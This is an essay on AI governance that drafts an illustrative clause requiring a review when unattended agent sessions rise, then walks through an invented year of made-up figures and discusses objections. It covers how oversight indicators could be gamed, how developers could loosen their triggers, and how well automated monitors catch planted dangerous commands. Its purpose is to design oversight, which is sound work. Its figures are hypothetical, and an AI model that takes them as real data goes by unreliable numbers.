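The example clause below uses made-up numbers. It is written for a hypothetical company whose ten reviewers can cover 6,000 unattended sessions a day. The company can expand its oversight by about 20% a quarter.

> **1. Indicator.** An unattended session is one in which the agent acts without a person approving each action. The company counts these sessions across all its agent products, including scheduled jobs. Every month it publishes their daily average and their share of all sessions.
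>
> **2. Triggers.** The head of deployment safety opens a review if:
> (a) unattended sessions average more than 6,000 a day in any month;
> (b) that average is more than 20% above its baseline, which is the reading from three months earlier or, if more recent, the last reading before the latest review under (b) ended; or
> (c) a randomised test of a new release cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, a rise in the unattended share of more than two percentage points over the previous version or more than three over the January version.
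>
> **3. Deadlines.** The head declares a trigger met within five working days and tells the chief executive, all staff and the outside auditor. The review ends within six weeks. If it is late, the company launches nothing that would raise the unattended share until the review ends.
>
> **4. Outcomes.** The review answers the five listed questions and chooses one or more outcomes: no action, with reasons; more oversight, by a stated date; a change to the product; or a limit on use. For a planned change, it also records the range of readings it expects, and a reading outside that range starts a new review. The company publishes a summary within two weeks.
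>
> **5. Amendments.** The auditor must approve any change to this clause, and the company publishes the change 30 days before it takes effect. No change may loosen a trigger during a review. If a definition changes, the company keeps publishing the old series for another year.

### Twelve months under the clause

The table applies the clause to an invented year. From November, the figures in brackets show *unchecked* sessions, in which neither a person nor an automated check examines each action.

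| Month | Sessions a day | Unattended share | Unattended sessions a day | Growth under (b) | What fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 15,000 | 24.0% | 3,600 | – | Nothing |
| February | 15,300 | 24.2% | 3,700 | – | Nothing; release B passes its test |
| March | 15,600 | 25.8% | 4,020 | – | Nothing; B goes to all users |
| April | 15,900 | 26.0% | 4,130 | 15% | Nothing |
| May | 16,200 | 26.2% | 4,240 | 15% | **(c)**, on the test of release C |
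| June | 16,500 | 26.4% | 4,360 | 8% | Nothing; a revised C passes |
| July | 22,000 | 25.2% | 5,540 | 34% | **(b)**, after a surge of new users |
| August | 25,000 | 24.9% | 6,230 | 47% | **(a)**; (b) is still met |
| September | 23,000 | 25.6% | 5,880 | −6% | **(c)**, on the test of release D |
| October | 22,000 | 26.2% | 5,770 | −7% | Nothing; notice of an amendment |
| November | 22,500 | 80% (10%) | 18,000 (2,250) | – | Nothing; D changes the default |
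| December | 23,000 | 81% (10%) | 18,630 (2,300) | 2% | Nothing |

From January to April, use grows steadily and no trigger fires. Growth of 15% over three months is slower than the company can expand its oversight. If use continued to grow at that pace, the count would still pass 6,000 in December and set off trigger (a).

Release B raises the unattended share by 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 1.9, so it passes. In May, release C raises the share by another 1.4 points and would also pass if the company compared it only with B. But C is 2.8 points above the January version, with an interval from 2.3 to 3.3, so the test cannot rule out a rise of more than three points. The review finds that C moved the switch for turning off approval prompts from the settings page to the opening screen. The company moves it back. The revised release is 1.8 points above the January version, with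 an interval from 1.3 to 2.3, and the company ships it to all users in July.

A free trial in July brings in many newcomers, and trigger (b) fires at the end of the month. The count passes 6,000 in August while that review is still open, so the company handles both triggers together. The review finds that new users' share of sessions rose from 80% in June to 90% in August. Had the mix of users stayed as it was in January, the unattended share would have risen from 26.4% to 27.2%, in line with its usual drift and the small effect of the revised release C. Users' habits have therefore hardly changed, but the reviewers are still overloaded. In mid-September, the company starts training two more reviewers, who will raise capacity to 7,200 sessions a day by mid-December. It also limits free-trial sign-ups until then.

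The clause does not prevent the overload in August, because trigger (b) fires only a month before the count passes the level and training takes three months. An alert level below 6,000, or a weekly check during promotions, would have given more notice.

In early September, the test of release D sets off trigger (c) by a wide margin. D makes an automated check the default in place of human approval, and the unattended share among its test users is 53 percentage points higher. The reviewers plant 100 dangerous commands in each mode. The automated check stops 88, and users stop 15. The reviewers approve the launch but find that the unattended share will no longer show how much users trust the agent. They recommend applying triggers (a) and (b) to unchecked sessions instead. Before D, these were the same as unattended sessions.

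A third of the reviewers' time will now go to examining the automated check's decisions, so the new level for trigger (a) is 4,000 unchecked sessions a day. The review also adds a quarterly test with planted commands and requires a new review if the check stops fewer than 85 out of 100. The forecast for after the launch is that 75–85% of sessions will be unattended and 8–12% will be unchecked. The auditor approves the amendment, the company gives notice on October 1, and D goes to all users on November 1.

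The November and December readings are within the expected ranges, so neither sets off a trigger. Trigger (b) starts again from the November reading, because otherwise the count of unchecked sessions could more than double from its new, lower level before setting off the trigger. When the two new reviewers start in December, the company can ask to raise the level of 4,000, but it needs the auditor's approval and must give 30 days' notice.

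### Is it too early for a mandate?

Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate specific interaction patterns. It says that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It bases this on its finding that experienced users tend to stop approving each action and instead step in when needed.

A duty to review does not prescribe any particular pattern of oversight, so the company in the example still complies when it replaces human approval with an automated check. Anthropic also says the focus should be on whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene, which is close to the review's third question.

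This answers only part of the objection, because any published number influences product design. A team that wants to avoid a review could bring back approval prompts to lower the unattended share, even if users click through them without reading. The review of release C came close to this, since it moved a switch without checking whether users who kept their prompts on caught more mistakes. A better clause would accept extra prompts as a remedy only if a test with planted commands showed that they worked.

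### Will the numbers go out of date?

Fixed numbers will go out of date, and the first one in the example lasts ten months. Karnofsky now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he expected. He warns that staff who find a rule unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose.

The developer can schedule a revision of the threshold every six months and keep publishing the old series to preserve the history. But an indicator growing as fast as Claude Code's longest turns did in late 2025 would almost triple in six months, so a threshold can be badly wrong before its next revision. A threshold that is too low causes an unnecessary review, while one that is too high leaves the rate and version triggers as the only protection.

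### Could the developer loosen the trigger?

A developer's incentive to loosen a trigger is strongest just before it fires. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making all policies hard to change for any reason.

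Advance notice and outside approval would stop a company from quietly raising a limit from 6,000 to 8,000 in the week when the count reaches 5,900. The ban on loosening a trigger during a review would stop it from doing so once a review has begun. The auditor should also treat a new definition as a possible loosening, because it can lower the count. After release D, the old definition would have given 18,000 sessions a day, three times the original limit.

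These protections are partial while the framework is voluntary, because the company chooses and pays the auditor and could delete the whole clause, including the rule on amendments. The Carnegie Endowment paper predicts that if-then commitments will, in the long run, depend on qualified outside auditors and on regulation. A law or a contract with customers could make the amendment rule binding.

Competition is a weaker excuse for dropping a review clause than for dropping a promise to pause. The same paper suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause", which releases a developer from them if a rival that does not follow them is close to building a more capable model. A usage clause has little need for an escape clause, because a review that takes a few weeks of staff time should not cause a developer to lose its lead.

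### Is a review just paperwork?

A company could hold every review on time and choose "no action" at each one. Karnofsky acknowledges a similar weakness in Anthropic's current policy, which requires the company to publish risk reports and safety goals but does not require either to be good. GovAI adds that Anthropic will effectively be evaluating its own work until more independent reviewers exist.

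Named outcomes and deadlines make an empty review easier to spot. An auditor can check a promise to train two reviewers by mid-December. There is also some evidence that mild consequences can work. Karnofsky thinks most of the old policy's force came from staff knowing that leadership had publicly committed to a goal, rather than from the threat of a pause. That is one insider's judgement about a company with many safety-minded employees, and it may not hold elsewhere.

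Heavier consequences would make the reviews more meaningful but would bring back the pressure not to declare a trigger met. The illustrative clause uses arithmetic to decide whether a trigger is met and leaves the outcome of the review to judgement, so the pressure moves to the choice of outcome. The only safeguards there are published reasons and an auditor who can read them. The invented year also makes the clause look better than it might in practice, because every review leads to something useful. A real auditor would need a way to tell a sensible "no action" decision from a lazy one, and could repeat the test with planted commands some months later. If people and monitors were stopping fewer of the commands after a series of "no action" reviews, those reviews had probably missed something.
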